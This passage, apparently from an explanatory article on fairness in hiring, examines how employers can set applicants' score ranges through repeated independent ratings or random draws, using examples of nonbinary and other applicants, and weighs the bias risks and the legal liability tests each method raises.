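#### Repeated ratings

An employer can have several people rate each applicant independently and use their disagreement to set the range. Suppose four raters give Max 80, 83, 87 and 90, and give Adam 84, 85, 85 and 86. If the range runs from the lowest rating to the highest, Max's is 80–90 and Adam's is 84–86. The original formula produced the same ranges, but here the difference comes from the ratings each person received. If the raters had disagreed as much about Adam, his range would have been as wide as Max's.

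This works only if the raters make different mistakes. If all four dislike nonbinary people, they may give Max 75, 76, 76 and 77, and the narrow range would make the employer confident in a biased result. Several copies of a screening model trained on the same data could have the same problem, since that data would include little about clinics. Raters can also learn an applicant's gender identity from the résumé or in an interview. Removing names and pronouns from written applications reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

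The employer should also apply the same procedure to everyone. Adding a rater can widen the gap between the lowest and highest ratings but can never narrow it, so an applicant with eight raters will tend to have a wider range than one with four. If an employer assigned extra raters only to nonbinary applicants, the ranges would again depend on gender identity. Salem and colleagues suggest collecting ratings until the employer is confident in each score to within about 5 points. That rule treats everyone alike, but it requires a measure of error that shrinks as ratings are added, such as the standard error of the average.

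Of these methods, repeated ratings and counts of similar work experience are the most likely to give Max a wide range for a reason that would also apply to Adam. No court appears to have ruled on using either in a screening model.

#### Random choice

A random draw among applicants whom the employer can't rank uses no information about anyone. If all four applicants get the range 80–90 and the employer can interview two, each has a 50 percent chance of an interview. Salem and colleagues note that the Second Circuit has accepted random selection from everyone who passes a test, or from an appropriate part of that group, when an employer can't justify ranking them.

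But drawing lots does not correct unfair score ranges. When the employer tossed a coin between Ben and Max, it had already excluded Adam because of the group in his record. Adam could not prove that he would have won a place through the draw, so the but-for test would be harder for him to meet. If a court accepted that the difference was based on sex, he could use the motivating-factor test instead. The employer would then struggle to limit its liability, because it could not prove that Adam would have lost the draw.
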